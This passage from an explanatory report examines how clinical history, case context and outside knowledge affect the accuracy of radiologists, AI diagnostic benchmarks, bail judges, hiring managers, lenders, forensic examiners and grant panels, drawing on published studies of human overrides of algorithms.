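*New methods give better estimates of changes in diagnostic accuracy* raises a related objection, that a simple comparison of readings with and without history can make history look helpful when it does harm. A radiologist who knows the history gives a reading that reflects both the image and the history, and the treating doctor, who also knows the history, may count it a second time. Suppose a patient has a 20% chance of pneumonia, or odds of 1 to 4. A persistent cough multiplies the odds by 3 and the X-ray multiplies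 them by 4, so the odds become 3 to 1, or 75%. If the radiologist's 75% already includes the cough and the treating doctor multiplies the odds by 3 again for the cough, they become 9 to 1, or 90%.

The proposed remedy is to combine the history with the reading, whether or not the radiologist knew the history, and compare the accuracy of the two combinations. This is the right comparison when someone else makes the final decision. When the reader makes that decision alone, as a privilege reviewer often does, comparing the readings directly is fine, because using the history is part of the job.

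### History and AI predictions in one experiment

Agarwal (not the Agarwal of the bank-loan study), Moehring and colleagues ran the most informative experiment for comparing experts with AI, reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford. The experiment varied whether the radiologists also had the patient's clinical history, an AI model's predictions, both or neither. The history consisted of the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The predictions came from CheXpert, which was trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays and uses only the image.

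Most of the radiologists read different patients in each of the four conditions. A group of 33 read the same 60 patients in all four, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient. The remaining 35 read 50 patients without the AI predictions and then again with them. The three versions of the experiment gave similar results.

For each patient, the radiologist estimated the probability of a finding, such as a cloudy area in the lungs. Agarwal and colleagues counted the finding as present if five chest specialists gave it an average probability above 50%, and measured how far the radiologist's estimate was from that answer. A radiologist who gave 70% for a finding counted as present was off by 30 percentage points. The average error was 22 percentage points.

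Clinical history reduced the error by 4.0%, a statistically significant change but only about 0.01 on this scale. The AI predictions didn't reduce it on average, even though they moved the radiologists' answers about 18% closer to the AI's. The predictions helped when the AI was confident that a finding was absent, and did harm when it was unsure. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that radiologists gave the AI too little weight and also treated its predictions as independent evidence, although those predictions and the radiologists' own judgments came largely from the same X-ray.

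On its own, CheXpert had an AUC of 0.85, meaning that when given a randomly chosen patient with the finding and another without it, it gave the first a higher probability 85% of the time. It did better than 78% of the radiologists. A statistical formula that combined the AI's predictions with the opinions of radiologists who had the history reached 0.88. So the radiologists contributed something that the AI lacked, but the increase doesn't show how much came from the history and how much from reading the image differently.

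A model with no history therefore outperformed most radiologists, even though the specialists who set the standard had the history. For these findings, differences in skill mattered more than the missing context. That probably isn't true of every question about an X-ray. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a cloudy area that could be fluid, pus or blood. A persistent cough suggests pneumonia, while its absence makes cancer more likely. A radiologist can see the cloudy area without the history but needs it to work out the cause. The history was also limited in some cases, where the treating doctor's notes gave only the main symptom or no clinical information.

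None of the patients had earlier X-rays, so the experiment leaves out one of the most useful kinds of context. A spot that has looked the same for five years is usually less worrying than one that wasn't there last year, and even the most skilled reader can't tell which is which from today's image alone. Earlier images are also easy to supply to a model, because the hospital already has them.

### What a written case gives away

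In all of these experiments, the radiologist received the patient's history. A doctor meeting a new patient has to ask for it, as when an emergency room doctor asks whether the patient takes blood thinners.

Most medical tests of AI skip this work by using a written case. The case's author has already questioned the patient, chosen the tests and usually learned the diagnosis before deciding what to include. If the case mentions that the patient keeps parrots, that detail is probably relevant. A model that gets the right answer has shown that it can interpret facts that someone else found and selected.

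Zhu, Li and Mao (2026), in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, estimated how much this helps, using real hospital records. They asked four small open models, all several generations old, to choose the main diagnosis from 50 categories. The models read four descriptions of each of 1,053 emergency admissions:

| What the model read | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Sex and main complaint | 25.2% |
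| Information available on arrival, including vital signs and past illnesses | 25.4% |
| A summary written in the style of an existing AI benchmark | 39.7% |
| The history in the discharge summary, written when the patient left hospital | 45.3% |

The scores are low because the models were weak and had 50 categories to choose from, so the differences between the rows matter more than the scores. The models scored 14 points higher with the benchmark-style summary than with the arrival information, and 20 points higher with the discharge history than with the arrival information. On 1,091 patients the researchers had held back, the gaps were 11 and 18 points.

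Removing the names of diagnoses from the text didn't shrink the gaps. Other words, such as "melena" (black stool from bleeding in the gut), were nearly as informative. Benchmark builders often filter out cases that name the diagnosis, but this result suggests that such filters don't solve the problem.

Zhu and colleagues treat the gaps as an upper limit on the effect of hindsight. The arrival records don't include the patient's account of the illness, which a doctor would have taken down that day. A patient may well have mentioned the black stool on arrival. So the 14 points reflect both what ordinary questioning would have produced and the author's knowledge of how the case ended, and the records don't allow anyone to separate the two.

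### Tests in which the model has to ask

A fairer test gives the model a sentence or two about the patient and requires it to ask for the rest. If the model then gets the diagnosis wrong because it didn't ask for a deciding fact that was available, the error counts as a lack of skill rather than missing information.

Microsoft built a well-known test of this kind, described in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025). It turns 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into exercises. The model starts with a short summary and can ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A second language model, the gatekeeper, holds the full case file and reveals only what the first one requests. Each visit costs $300 and each test has a realistic price, so ordering everything is expensive.

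They also built a system called MAI-DxO, in which one model plays five doctors. One of the five looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, and another objects to expensive tests that would add little. These were the results in 2025:

| Who made the diagnosis | Accuracy | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 general physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
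| MAI-DxO with o3, on a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

One case shows how much a single question can matter. A man in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer, which both o3 and MAI-DxO, a system running on the same o3, could have learned by asking. On its own, o3 suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and gave a wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO considered early on that the patient might have swallowed something in the hospital, asked about hand sanitizer, and gave the right diagnosis for $795.

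The comparison put the physicians at a disadvantage. They were all generalists, who would normally refer cases like these to a specialist, and Nori and colleagues barred them from looking anything up because the published cases were online. Microsoft published updated results in October 2026. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), MAI-DxO was about 83% accurate, and physicians who could look things up were about 36% accurate. Physicians had scored 20% in 2025, and access to references is a likely reason for the increase. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, again describes the comparison group as general physicians, so the test still doesn't show how the system would compare with specialists.

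The cases are also unusual because none of the patients were healthy or had a trivial complaint. Nori and colleagues point out that they therefore couldn't measure how often the system would diagnose a disease in someone who has none.

The gatekeeper knows the diagnosis, so it might give hints. Physicians checked 508 of its replies and found only eight that were questionable and none that gave the diagnosis away. Zhu and colleagues looked for the same problem in other models and found that telling a simulator the diagnosis barely changed how informative its invented laboratory results were.

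### Separating poor questioning from poor reasoning

Nori and colleagues don't report how the models in Microsoft's test do with the full file, so the test doesn't show how much accuracy a model loses by having to ask. *Hx2Dx* (Ravenda, Cesarini and colleagues, 2026) makes that comparison with 1,000 cases from the same journal. Each model got every case in two forms. One gave it the patient's whole story and all the test results at once. The other gave it one sentence to start from and up to 50 turns to question a simulated patient and order tests.

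They then added a third condition. They took the conversations of the best questioner, GLM 5.3 Flash, removed its diagnoses, and asked the other models to diagnose the patients from those conversations. The table gives the share of diagnoses that were at least partly correct:

| Model | Whole case | Own questions | GLM's questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 83.9% | 47.4% | 56.3% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 79.7% | 54.4% | (same) |
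| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.1% | 50.3% | 54.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 74.7% | 38.5% | 52.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 57.9% | 23.6% | 48.0% |
| Ministral 8B | 56.1% | 21.9% | 45.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 25.7% | 44.9% |

Every model scored between 25 and 37 points lower when it had to ask questions than when it was given the whole case. GPT-6 Luna ranked first at diagnosing from the whole case but only third when it asked its own questions, so people who rely on a ranking based on written cases can choose the wrong model for talking to patients.

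Llama 4 Scout lost 34 points when it had to ask for information, and GLM's questions recovered 24 of them, which suggests that most of the loss came from asking the wrong things. GPT-6 Luna lost 36.5 points and recovered only 9. It could apparently have used much more information than even the best questioner obtained.

The third column probably overstates the value of good questions slightly. The conversations included GLM's written interpretations of X-rays and other images, so a weaker model got some of GLM's skill along with the facts. The whole case also contains every test the hospital ran, including biopsies that may settle the diagnosis on their own. A doctor early in an investigation wouldn't have those results yet.

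Asking more questions didn't reliably improve diagnosis. Conversations that ended in a wrong diagnosis were usually slightly longer than those that ended in a correct one. GPT-6 Luna and Gemma 3 27B both used nearly all 50 turns, yet their accuracy differed by over 20 points.

Models often order a test that the real patient never had, and the two benchmarks handle this differently. Ravenda and colleagues tell the model that the result is unavailable, so it never sees an invented finding. Nori and colleagues tried this first, but found that it gave the model a clue by revealing that the real doctors hadn't ordered the test. It also discouraged reasonable lines of inquiry. Their gatekeeper therefore makes up a result that fits the rest of the case. Neither solution is perfect, and scores from the two benchmarks aren't directly comparable.

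Ravenda and colleagues didn't include the strongest models of 2026, which seem to be good at questioning patients. *KlinikeBench* (2026) tested 31 models on 333 interactive cases, each with a list of questions that the model must ask. Claude Opus 5 covered 89.9% of the required questions and got 90.7% of the diagnoses right. GPT-5.6 Sol covered 90.8% of the questions. But Claude Opus 5 completed only 44.1% of the required clinical actions, and it met every requirement in just 29.4% of cases, the best result of any model. On this benchmark, these models now fall short more often by reaching the right diagnosis without doing everything required than by failing to question the patient.

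### Patients who don't know what matters

The simulated patients in these tests answer clearly and stay on the subject. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues used real people instead. They gave 1,298 adults in the UK a written description of a medical problem, such as a sudden, very severe headache, and asked each to imagine having it at home. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the problem and choose what to do, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Some used a language model, and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

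Given the whole description, the models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, worse than the control group, and were no better than that group at choosing what to do. The models date from 2024, so the scores are out of date, but the way the errors arose still matters.

Missing facts account for only part of the drop. Bean and colleagues also recorded what the models said in the conversations, and on average a model mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of them. So about 26 points of the drop came from conversations in which the model never mentioned a relevant condition, and at least 34 more came from people leaving a correct suggestion out of their final answer. The models typically offered two or three possibilities, of which only about a third were right, and users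 were hardly better than chance at picking the right ones.

Missing facts explain part of the first loss. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, and in 16 the user's first message left out important information. In seven of those, the user added more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. The participants had every fact on the page but didn't know which ones the model needed. A doctor would have asked for the missing facts, and a better model might too.

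Missing facts did not cause all of the errors. Two users described the symptoms of a brain hemorrhage in very similar words, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Bean and colleagues repeated the experiment with language models playing the patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real people did. Their scores didn't predict which scenarios real people would find hard. This is a problem for every benchmark that relies on simulated patients, including those of Microsoft and of Ravenda and colleagues. A model that questions a simulated patient well may do much worse with someone who is frightened, forgets the name of a medicine, or is too embarrassed to mention the black stool. Microsoft plans to test MAI-DxO with real patients at an American medical center, 凤凰网 reports.

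## When outside knowledge helps and when it misleads

Most of the evidence so far suggests that experts decide better when they know more. A patient's history usually made radiologists somewhat more accurate, and ExpertTest detected that emergency physicians' decisions drew on useful knowledge missing from a nine-fact score. But psychologists have argued since the 1950s that people with extra information often predict worse than a simple formula that lacks it. If this is also true of lawyers and grant panels, a model may lose little by seeing only the document.

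### Meehl's formulas and the broken leg

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of predicting outcomes such as whether a prisoner will break parole. A clinician studies the case, often interviews the person, and forms a judgment. A statistical rule combines a few recorded facts in a fixed way, for example by adding up points. Meehl found about 20 studies that compared the two using the same information, and the clinicians weren't clearly more accurate in any of them. In 1966 another psychologist, Jack Sawyer, added studies in which the clinicians had extra information, such as from an interview, and still found no sign that they did better.

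Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes Meehl's 1996 preface, which reports that at most 5% of 136 studies favored the clinician. William Grove and colleagues published the full analysis in 2000, with slightly different figures. Rules did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the method of analysis, and clinicians did substantially better in 6% to 16%. The rest were close to ties. Clinicians did relatively badly when the information included an interview, even though an interview provides the kind of personal context that should have helped them.

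Some psychologists rejected the whole comparison. Gordon Allport argued that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it doesn't follow that this particular delinquent has an 80% chance of doing so. He will either reoffend or not, and somebody who understood him well enough would know which. Meehl answered that clinicians who have such understanding will be right more often than the formula, and that anyone can check this by counting correct predictions.

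Meehl didn't think people should always follow the formula, though. He imagined a sociologist whose equation gives Professor X a 90% chance of going to the movies tonight. If the sociologist then hears that the professor has just broken a leg, it would be silly to stick with the equation. Broken legs are too rare to be worth including in the formula, but anyone who hears of one knows the professor will probably stay home. Similarly, knowing Dana's job could be a good reason to overrule a model that has labelled the email "not privileged".

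In practice, people find too many "broken legs", or reasons to override the formula. In a 1989 review quoted by CogSci Summaries, Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl wrote that clinicians left to themselves "apparently identify too many 'exceptions'" and are more accurate overall if they follow the formula.

This can happen even when the extra information is true. At 90%, the odds are nine to one that the professor goes out. A new fact justifies the opposite prediction only if it is more than nine times as common on evenings when the professor stays home as on evenings out. A broken leg easily meets that standard. But if looking tired is only twice as common on evenings at home, the odds fall to nine to two, and going to the movies is still the better prediction.

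Over 1,000 such evenings, the formula is right 900 times. Suppose a broken leg explains 20 of the 100 evenings the professor stays home. A friend who overrides the formula on those 20 evenings is right 920 times. But if the friend also overrides it on 55 evenings when the professor looks tired, and is right on 10 of them and wrong on 45, the total falls to 885. The friend is then less accurate than the formula, despite having two useful pieces of information that it lacks.

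### Managers and judges who overrule a formula

Hiring managers seem to make this mistake. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that had begun using an online test to rate applicants green, yellow or red. The jobs were like data entry or call-center work. Half of the workers left within 99 days, after weeks of paid training, so the firms wanted people who would stay. Managers had the résumé and an interview as well as the color, and could hire whomever they liked.

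Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a manager hired an applicant with a worse color rating on the test over one with a better rating. Managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed 6% to 7% less time. If managers made exceptions only when they knew something useful, those who made more of them should have hired better workers. Introducing the test lengthened stays by about a quarter at locations with an average exception rate, but by less than half as much where the rate was one standard deviation higher.

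A manager might have had an unusually weak set of green applicants that month. To check this, Hoffman and colleagues looked at better-rated applicants whom a manager had passed over and then hired in a later month. The passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer than the red applicants hired ahead of them, and the passed-over yellows stayed about 12% longer. Greens stayed only 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, which could be chance. Workers hired by exception-prone managers also produced no more per hour, so the managers weren't giving up longer stays in exchange for higher output.

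The records don't show job offers, so some apparent exceptions may be cases where the green applicant turned the job down. That explanation is less likely because the result held when Hoffman and colleagues kept only the months with enough green applicants to fill every job. The kind of job is a more serious limit, since the work was simple and solitary and the managers rarely supervised the people they hired. Hoffman and colleagues expect a manager's impressions to be worth more in skilled work.

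Judges who set bail decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, and they have more information than the hiring managers did. They see the defendant in court and hear the lawyers argue. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) estimated that in New York City, an algorithm making these decisions from only the case file and criminal record could have cut crime by up to 24.7% while jailing the same number of people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime.

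They then trained a second algorithm to predict the judges' decisions, again from the file. Releasing defendants according to these predictions produced better results than the judges' actual decisions did. An algorithm that imitates a judge keeps the judge's usual way of weighing the file and drops everything else, including the defendant's manner in court and the judge's mood that day. On average, these other influences apparently made the judges' decisions worse.

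### Outcomes that nobody observes

Estimates like these are hard to make because nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done if released. *The Selective Labels Problem* gives this difficulty its name. Researchers can observe an outcome only if the decision-maker allowed it to happen, so the observed cases aren't a random sample.

Suppose a judge hears 1,000 cases and releases 700 defendants, of whom 105 miss a court date or commit a new offense. An algorithm would also release 700, including 600 of the people the judge released. Of those 600, 75 missed a court date or committed a new offense. We don't know how many of the other 100 would have done so, because the judge jailed them, so the algorithm's total could be from 75 to 175.

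The researcher could estimate how many of the 100 jailed defendants would have offended by looking at defendants with similar files who went free, but that assumes the judge knew nothing useful beyond the file, which is what the researcher set out to test. If 12% of the released defendants offended, applying that rate to the 100 gives the algorithm a total of 87, well below the judge's 105. But the judge may have jailed the 100 for a reason that isn't in the file, such as threats they made in the courtroom. If half of them would have offended, the algorithm's total is 125 and the judge did better.

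Kleinberg and colleagues avoided this by using differences between judges. Which judge a defendant gets is close to random, so lenient and strict judges hear similar cases. If a lenient judge releases 90% of defendants, the outcomes for all of those defendants are known. The algorithm can then jail the riskiest of them until only 70% of the original group is free, and the researchers can compare the result with the record of a strict judge who released 70%.

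Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, developed a related method and applied it to a large mid-Atlantic city where judges already received an algorithm's recommendation. Among defendants with low risk scores, judges who release 60% might see 10% get into trouble, while those who release 80% might see 12%. Extending that trend to a judge who releases everyone gives an estimate of 14%, which includes the people most judges would have jailed. Repeating this for different risk-score cutoffs shows how the algorithm would have done at each judge's own release rate. On this comparison, a judge who overrides the algorithm only out of leniency will match it, while one who disagrees with it about who is dangerous will do better or worse.

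When judges overrode the algorithm, they raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points on average, an increase of about 15%. In these cases, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm.

The better and weaker judges had similar politics and years of experience, so a court couldn't have identified the better ones by seniority. Both groups also used the recorded facts in much the same way, but they differed in how they used everything else. When Angelova and colleagues built an algorithm to imitate each group from the recorded facts, the better judges outperformed their algorithm and the weaker judges did worse than theirs. Kleinberg's average therefore probably hides some judges whose outside knowledge is valuable.

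Angelova and colleagues have some evidence about what that knowledge is. After hearing the case of a defendant who had committed a serious violent offense while free before trial, the weaker judges became much more likely to jail other defendants who were low-risk, with no detectable benefit. In a survey about setting money bail, they gave far more weight than the better judges to demographic factors such as race, and less to mental health, substance abuse and whether the defendant could pay. The survey records only what judges say they consider, so it is weaker evidence than the court records. Still, if courts recorded some of these facts, such as defendants' finances and treatment history, the weaker judges and the algorithm could use them too.

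Another way to deal with missing outcomes, proposed in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), is to use the experts' decisions instead where experts nearly always agree. This is reasonable if agreement comes from knowledge, but if the experts share a prejudice, the model will learn it as fact. Outcomes are also missing in privilege review, because a judge rarely rules on an email that the company withheld and nobody challenged.

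### Overrides that seem to help

A software fault let researchers observe how people deal with wrong scores. Call workers at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide whether a report of abuse or neglect needs an investigation. Since August 2016, a tool has given them a risk score from 1 to 20, based on administrative records about the family. If the tool rates a child's risk of removal from the home high enough, an investigation is "mandatory", and a worker can refuse it only with a supervisor's approval.

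For a time, the tool wrongly put zeros into some of its calculations, and workers saw scores that were too high or too low. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that workers were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even when refusing meant asking a supervisor. Neither blind trust in the tool nor a general dislike of algorithms would explain this difference, because neither depends on whether the score is right.

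The workers knew what the caller had said, which the tool's inputs didn't include, but they could also open the administrative records that the tool was supposed to summarize. A worker who saw a low score beside a long history of earlier reports had good reason to doubt the score, even without information from the call. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from rechecking the tool's inputs. The corrected score is also only a prediction, so moving toward it suggests, but doesn't prove, that the workers made better choices for the children.

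Lending provides cleaner evidence because researchers can assign discretion at random. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, worked with a platform that gives companies a credit score and a recommended credit limit for each of their business customers. Of 428 companies, half received a slider that let them adjust the recommendation to reflect their "expertise and private information". The others continued to get the recommendation alone. (Costello sits on the platform's advisory board.)

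Lenders with the slider made the largest changes for customers with little public information and for those whom competitors also wanted. Their customers' payments and later credit scores improved more than the control group's, but the improvement came only from private firms with no public financial statements and no social media accounts. The slider made no detectable difference for firms with social media accounts, apparently because the model had already used the public information and lenders had little to add.

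Where competition was high, credit risk got worse, but those customers ordered more. Costello and colleagues suggest the lenders knowingly accepted risk in return for sales. If so, a test that scored them only on late payments would have counted a sensible business decision as an error. The model was built for a narrower goal than the lenders had, just as a relevance model is built for a narrower goal than a lead lawyer has when also thinking about the next negotiation.

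*Rise of the Machines*, a randomized experiment in car lending, suggests that hard cases should not automatically go to people. Algorithmic underwriting produced 10.2% higher profits and 6.8% fewer defaults than human underwriting. People did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but worse on risky, complex ones. The file on a complex loan can be complete but hard to weigh, and algorithms are good at weighing information. The private firms in the slider experiment were hard for a different reason, because relevant facts were missing and the lender might have them.

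Incentives also affect how people use what they know. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied a small-business lender where loan officers make the final decision after an AI recommendation. The officers added more profit when they used soft information, such as an explanation for an odd cash flow, and less when their own interests conflicted with the lender's. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes another field experiment, by Tian Lu, in which loan officers decided more accurately and fairly when encouraged to evaluate AI recommendations critically. This is compatible with the hiring result, since a careful officer will often conclude that the recommendation is right.

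### Context as a source of bias

Hiring managers and judges gave too much weight to what they knew. Context can also change how an expert reads the evidence itself. In 2006, the psychologist Itiel Dror and two colleagues gave each of five fingerprint examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had declared a match about five years earlier. The examiners didn't know that the prints came from their own old cases. A colleague told them that these were the prints that the FBI had notoriously matched by mistake after the 2004 Madrid train bombings, and asked them to ignore this and judge only the prints. Three now said the prints didn't match, one couldn't decide, and only one still called them a match.

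The Madrid story was an unusually strong hint, so Dror and David Charlton next tested more ordinary ones, such as saying that the suspect had confessed or had been in custody at the time of the crime. Six examiners each looked at eight pairs from their own past cases. They changed 4 of 24 decisions when they had such a hint and 2 of 24 when they had none. With numbers this small, the difference could easily be chance, and the two changes without a hint are reviewer noise. Together, the experiments show that context can sway an experienced examiner, but not how often it does in routine work.

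A confession is good evidence about who committed a crime, but it can bias a fingerprint examiner, whose job is to say whether two fingerprints match. The jury will hear about the confession anyway, so if it has already influenced the examiner, the jury will count it twice, like the doctor who counts a patient's cough again after the radiologist has allowed for it. By contrast, a detective deciding whom to arrest should use both the confession and the prints.

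The same test applies to the Dana email. Dana's job is directly relevant to whether the email is privileged. Whether the email would embarrass the client is irrelevant, but a reviewer who knows it would may be more inclined to call it privileged. An earlier reviewer's decision is harder to classify. It may reflect useful knowledge, but a second reviewer who sees it before deciding can no longer provide an independent check.

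Even harmless-looking information can make a prediction worse by distracting from better information. In a study published in 2013, Jason Dana, Robyn Dawes and Nathanael Peterson asked students to predict other students' grades for the coming term. The predictors always had the other students' past grades, which are a good guide, and they also interviewed some of them. Their predictions correlated with the real grades at about 0.6 without an interview and about 0.3 with one.

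In some interviews, the interviewee secretly followed a rule that made the answers effectively random, and no interviewer noticed. Interviewers who heard random answers felt they had got to know the interviewee at least as well as those who heard honest answers. People are good at making a coherent story out of whatever they hear, and interviewers then weigh that story against the interviewee's past grades.

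The interviewers were untrained students who could ask whatever they liked, and past grades predict future grades so well that an interview could add little. A trained interviewer who asks every candidate the same job-related questions may well learn something useful. But the random interviews are a strong warning against asking experts whether their context helped, because these interviewers would have said yes about answers that contained no information.

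### Controlling what an examiner learns, and when

Forensic scientists can't simply withhold all context, because some of it is necessary. A DNA analyst eventually has to see the suspect's profile to compare it with the sample from the crime scene. In 2008, Dan Krane and colleagues proposed a procedure called sequential unmasking, which controls the order in which the analyst receives information. A simple version has four steps:

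1. Someone who knows the case decides which facts the analyst needs and holds back the rest.
2. The analyst studies the crime-scene sample alone and writes down what it shows, including which parts are unclear.
3. The analyst then receives the suspect's profile and compares the two.
4. If the analyst now wants to change the first reading, the file keeps both versions and the reason for the change.

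The order matters most when a sample is poor. A faint mark might be part of somebody's DNA profile or an artifact of the test. An analyst who has already seen the suspect's profile may count the mark as real if the profile has one in the same position, and dismiss it if not. Writing down the reading before seeing the profile prevents this. Dror and colleagues later extended the idea to fingerprints and other comparisons, and limited how far examiners may revise their first reading.

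Sequential unmasking takes time, and a small laboratory may not have a second person to manage the information. That person also needs to judge relevance correctly, since withholding a fact the analyst needs would cause a different kind of error. Dror's experiments support the reasoning behind the procedure, but they didn't test whether it makes casework more accurate.

A law firm could easily adapt this procedure. The reviewer would read the Dana email, note a provisional decision and the facts that would change it, then open the staff directory, and finally look at earlier reviewers' decisions. This order would reduce bias, and the notes would show which decisions depended on outside facts and which the reviewer had reached from the text.

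### Grant panels and the people they know

Grant review is a hard case because knowing an applicant can help reviewers judge her work or lead them to favor her. Panel members may know that she runs careful experiments and finishes what she starts, but they may also know that she trained with one of them.

Sandström and Thelwall (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*, compared language models with panels on 142 applications for Swedish medical research fellowships from 1994. Six open models, all small enough for a funder to run itself, scored the research question, the methodology and the applicant's competence from 0 to 4. On average, their rankings correlated with the panels' rankings at only 0.22. Where two panels had scored the same proposal, their rankings correlated with each other at 0.62, but this figure comes from only 26 proposals, and the true value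 could plausibly be anywhere from 0.32 to 0.81.

The models had less information than the panels. Sandström and Thelwall removed personal information from the applications but still asked the models to rate the applicant's competence. Panel members could draw on what they knew about the applicant, which may have been a good deal in a small country's medical research community. Sandström and Thelwall suggest that this tacit and background knowledge may explain part of the gap. The panels probably also considered the quality of the laboratory where the applicant planned to work, which the models would not have taken into account.

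Other explanations are possible. The proposals were over thirty years old, many were machine translations, and the figures were missing. The models weren't the strongest of 2026 either. Reading the full proposal instead of the title and summary didn't clearly help them, which suggests they were mostly guessing from the topic and style. A model that gains nothing from the full proposal might also make poor use of facts about the applicant.

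These applications were already famous because Christine Wennerås and Agnes Wold had used the same competition in 1997 to study favoritism. They compared the competence scores with the applicants' publications and found that a woman had to be about two and a half times as productive as the average man to get the same score. Applicants with ties to a panel member also scored higher than others with similar publications, even though the council's rules barred that member from scoring them.

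So the panels' knowledge of the applicants may be why they predicted each other's scores better than the models did, and it may also be why their scores were unfair. Suppose researchers gave a model each applicant's name, sex and supervisor, and its correlation with the panels' scores rose from 0.22 to 0.40. The model might have become better at recognizing promising scientists, or it might have learned whom the panels favored, and the correlation alone wouldn't show which. Agreement between panels doesn't settle the matter either, since two panels can share a prejudice.

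A later study of Swedish medical grants from 2004 (Sandström and Hällsten, 2008) found that applicants with ties to reviewers still had an advantage, but that women now scored slightly higher than comparable men. The panel's interest in the host laboratory could also explain some of the apparent favoritism in 1994 if the best laboratories supplied both strong applicants and panel members, a possibility that publication counts can't rule out.

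Testing whether reviewers' knowledge is useful requires knowing how the projects turned out. Danielle Li and Leila Agha (2015) compared review scores with outcomes for more than 130,000 grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Better scores predicted more publications and citations, even among applicants with similar publication records and institutions. This is good evidence that reviewers added information that isn't in a CV. But the selective labels problem applies here too, since rejected projects mostly have no results to count. Citations may also partly reflect the same reputations that impressed the reviewers.

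Li (2017) estimated reviewers' expertise and bias separately at the NIH. Reviewers favored projects in their own area, but they were also better at telling which of those were good. On balance, their expertise improved decisions more than their bias harmed them. A rule that excluded everyone with an interest in the field would therefore make decisions more impartial but possibly worse.

Langfeldt, Aksnes and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores*, had three models score 58 journal articles that a university department had already rated internally. The models' scores correlated moderately with the department's, whether the models received the full article or only the title and abstract. An abstract isn't enough to judge whether a study is sound, so the models must have been predicting scores from features that tend to go with good ones.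 A buyer who looked only at the scores would miss that the experts' written reports were more specific and drew on knowledge of the field, while ChatGPT's were general and repetitive.

Guesses can still be useful if a funder treats them as guesses. The Spanish foundation La Caixa uses models to flag weak proposals, but it rejects a flagged proposal without full review only if two human experts also judge it weak after a quick read. This gives two people a chance to notice an applicant's promise when it isn't visible in the proposal.

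### When intuition deserves trust

Gary Klein, who studied the fire commanders, was known for admiring expert intuition, and Daniel Kahneman for cataloguing its errors. They spent several years trying to work out where they disagreed, and in 2009 published *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise: A Failure to Disagree*. They concluded that people can develop skilled intuition only if their environment is regular enough for cues to predict what happens, and they get enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn those cues. An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether either condition holds.

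Fires follow physical laws, and a fire commander finds out within minutes whether the water is working. Someone who predicts political events decades ahead has neither advantage. Many professionals fall between these cases, with good intuitions about one part of their job and poor ones about another, and they often don't know where the boundary is. Kahneman and Klein thought formulas outperform people most where the cues are weak, because people miss such cues or use them inconsistently.

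These conditions fit the override studies fairly well. Bail judges may find out that someone they released has committed a crime, but never that someone they jailed would have been harmless. The hiring managers rarely worked with the people they chose. Companies that sell on credit, by contrast, know each month who has paid. The conditions don't explain why a tenth of the judges did so well with the same feedback as the rest, so they are better for identifying which professions' judgment to doubt than which individuals'.

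Feedback can also be misleading. Kahneman and Klein retell a story about an early twentieth-century physician who was remarkably good at predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He examined their tongues with his fingers and didn't wash his hands between patients, so he was infecting them. Each correct prediction made him more confident. A privilege reviewer who withholds too much may get similar encouragement if nobody challenges the withheld emails.

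Kahneman and Klein's conditions matter most when a reviewer overrides a model because of a feeling. A colleague can check the staff directory if the reviewer's reason is that Dana is the company's lawyer. But if the reason is that the email looks odd, the colleague needs to know how often emails that looked odd to that reviewer have turned out to be privileged, and few law firms keep a record of that.

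## What benchmarks leave out

Most published scores for AI models come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed method of scoring. Benchmark builders often start from work that somebody did and change it until someone unfamiliar with it can do it. As a guide to real work, the model's score becomes too low when these changes remove knowledge a worker would have had, and too high when they supply knowledge a worker would have had to find.

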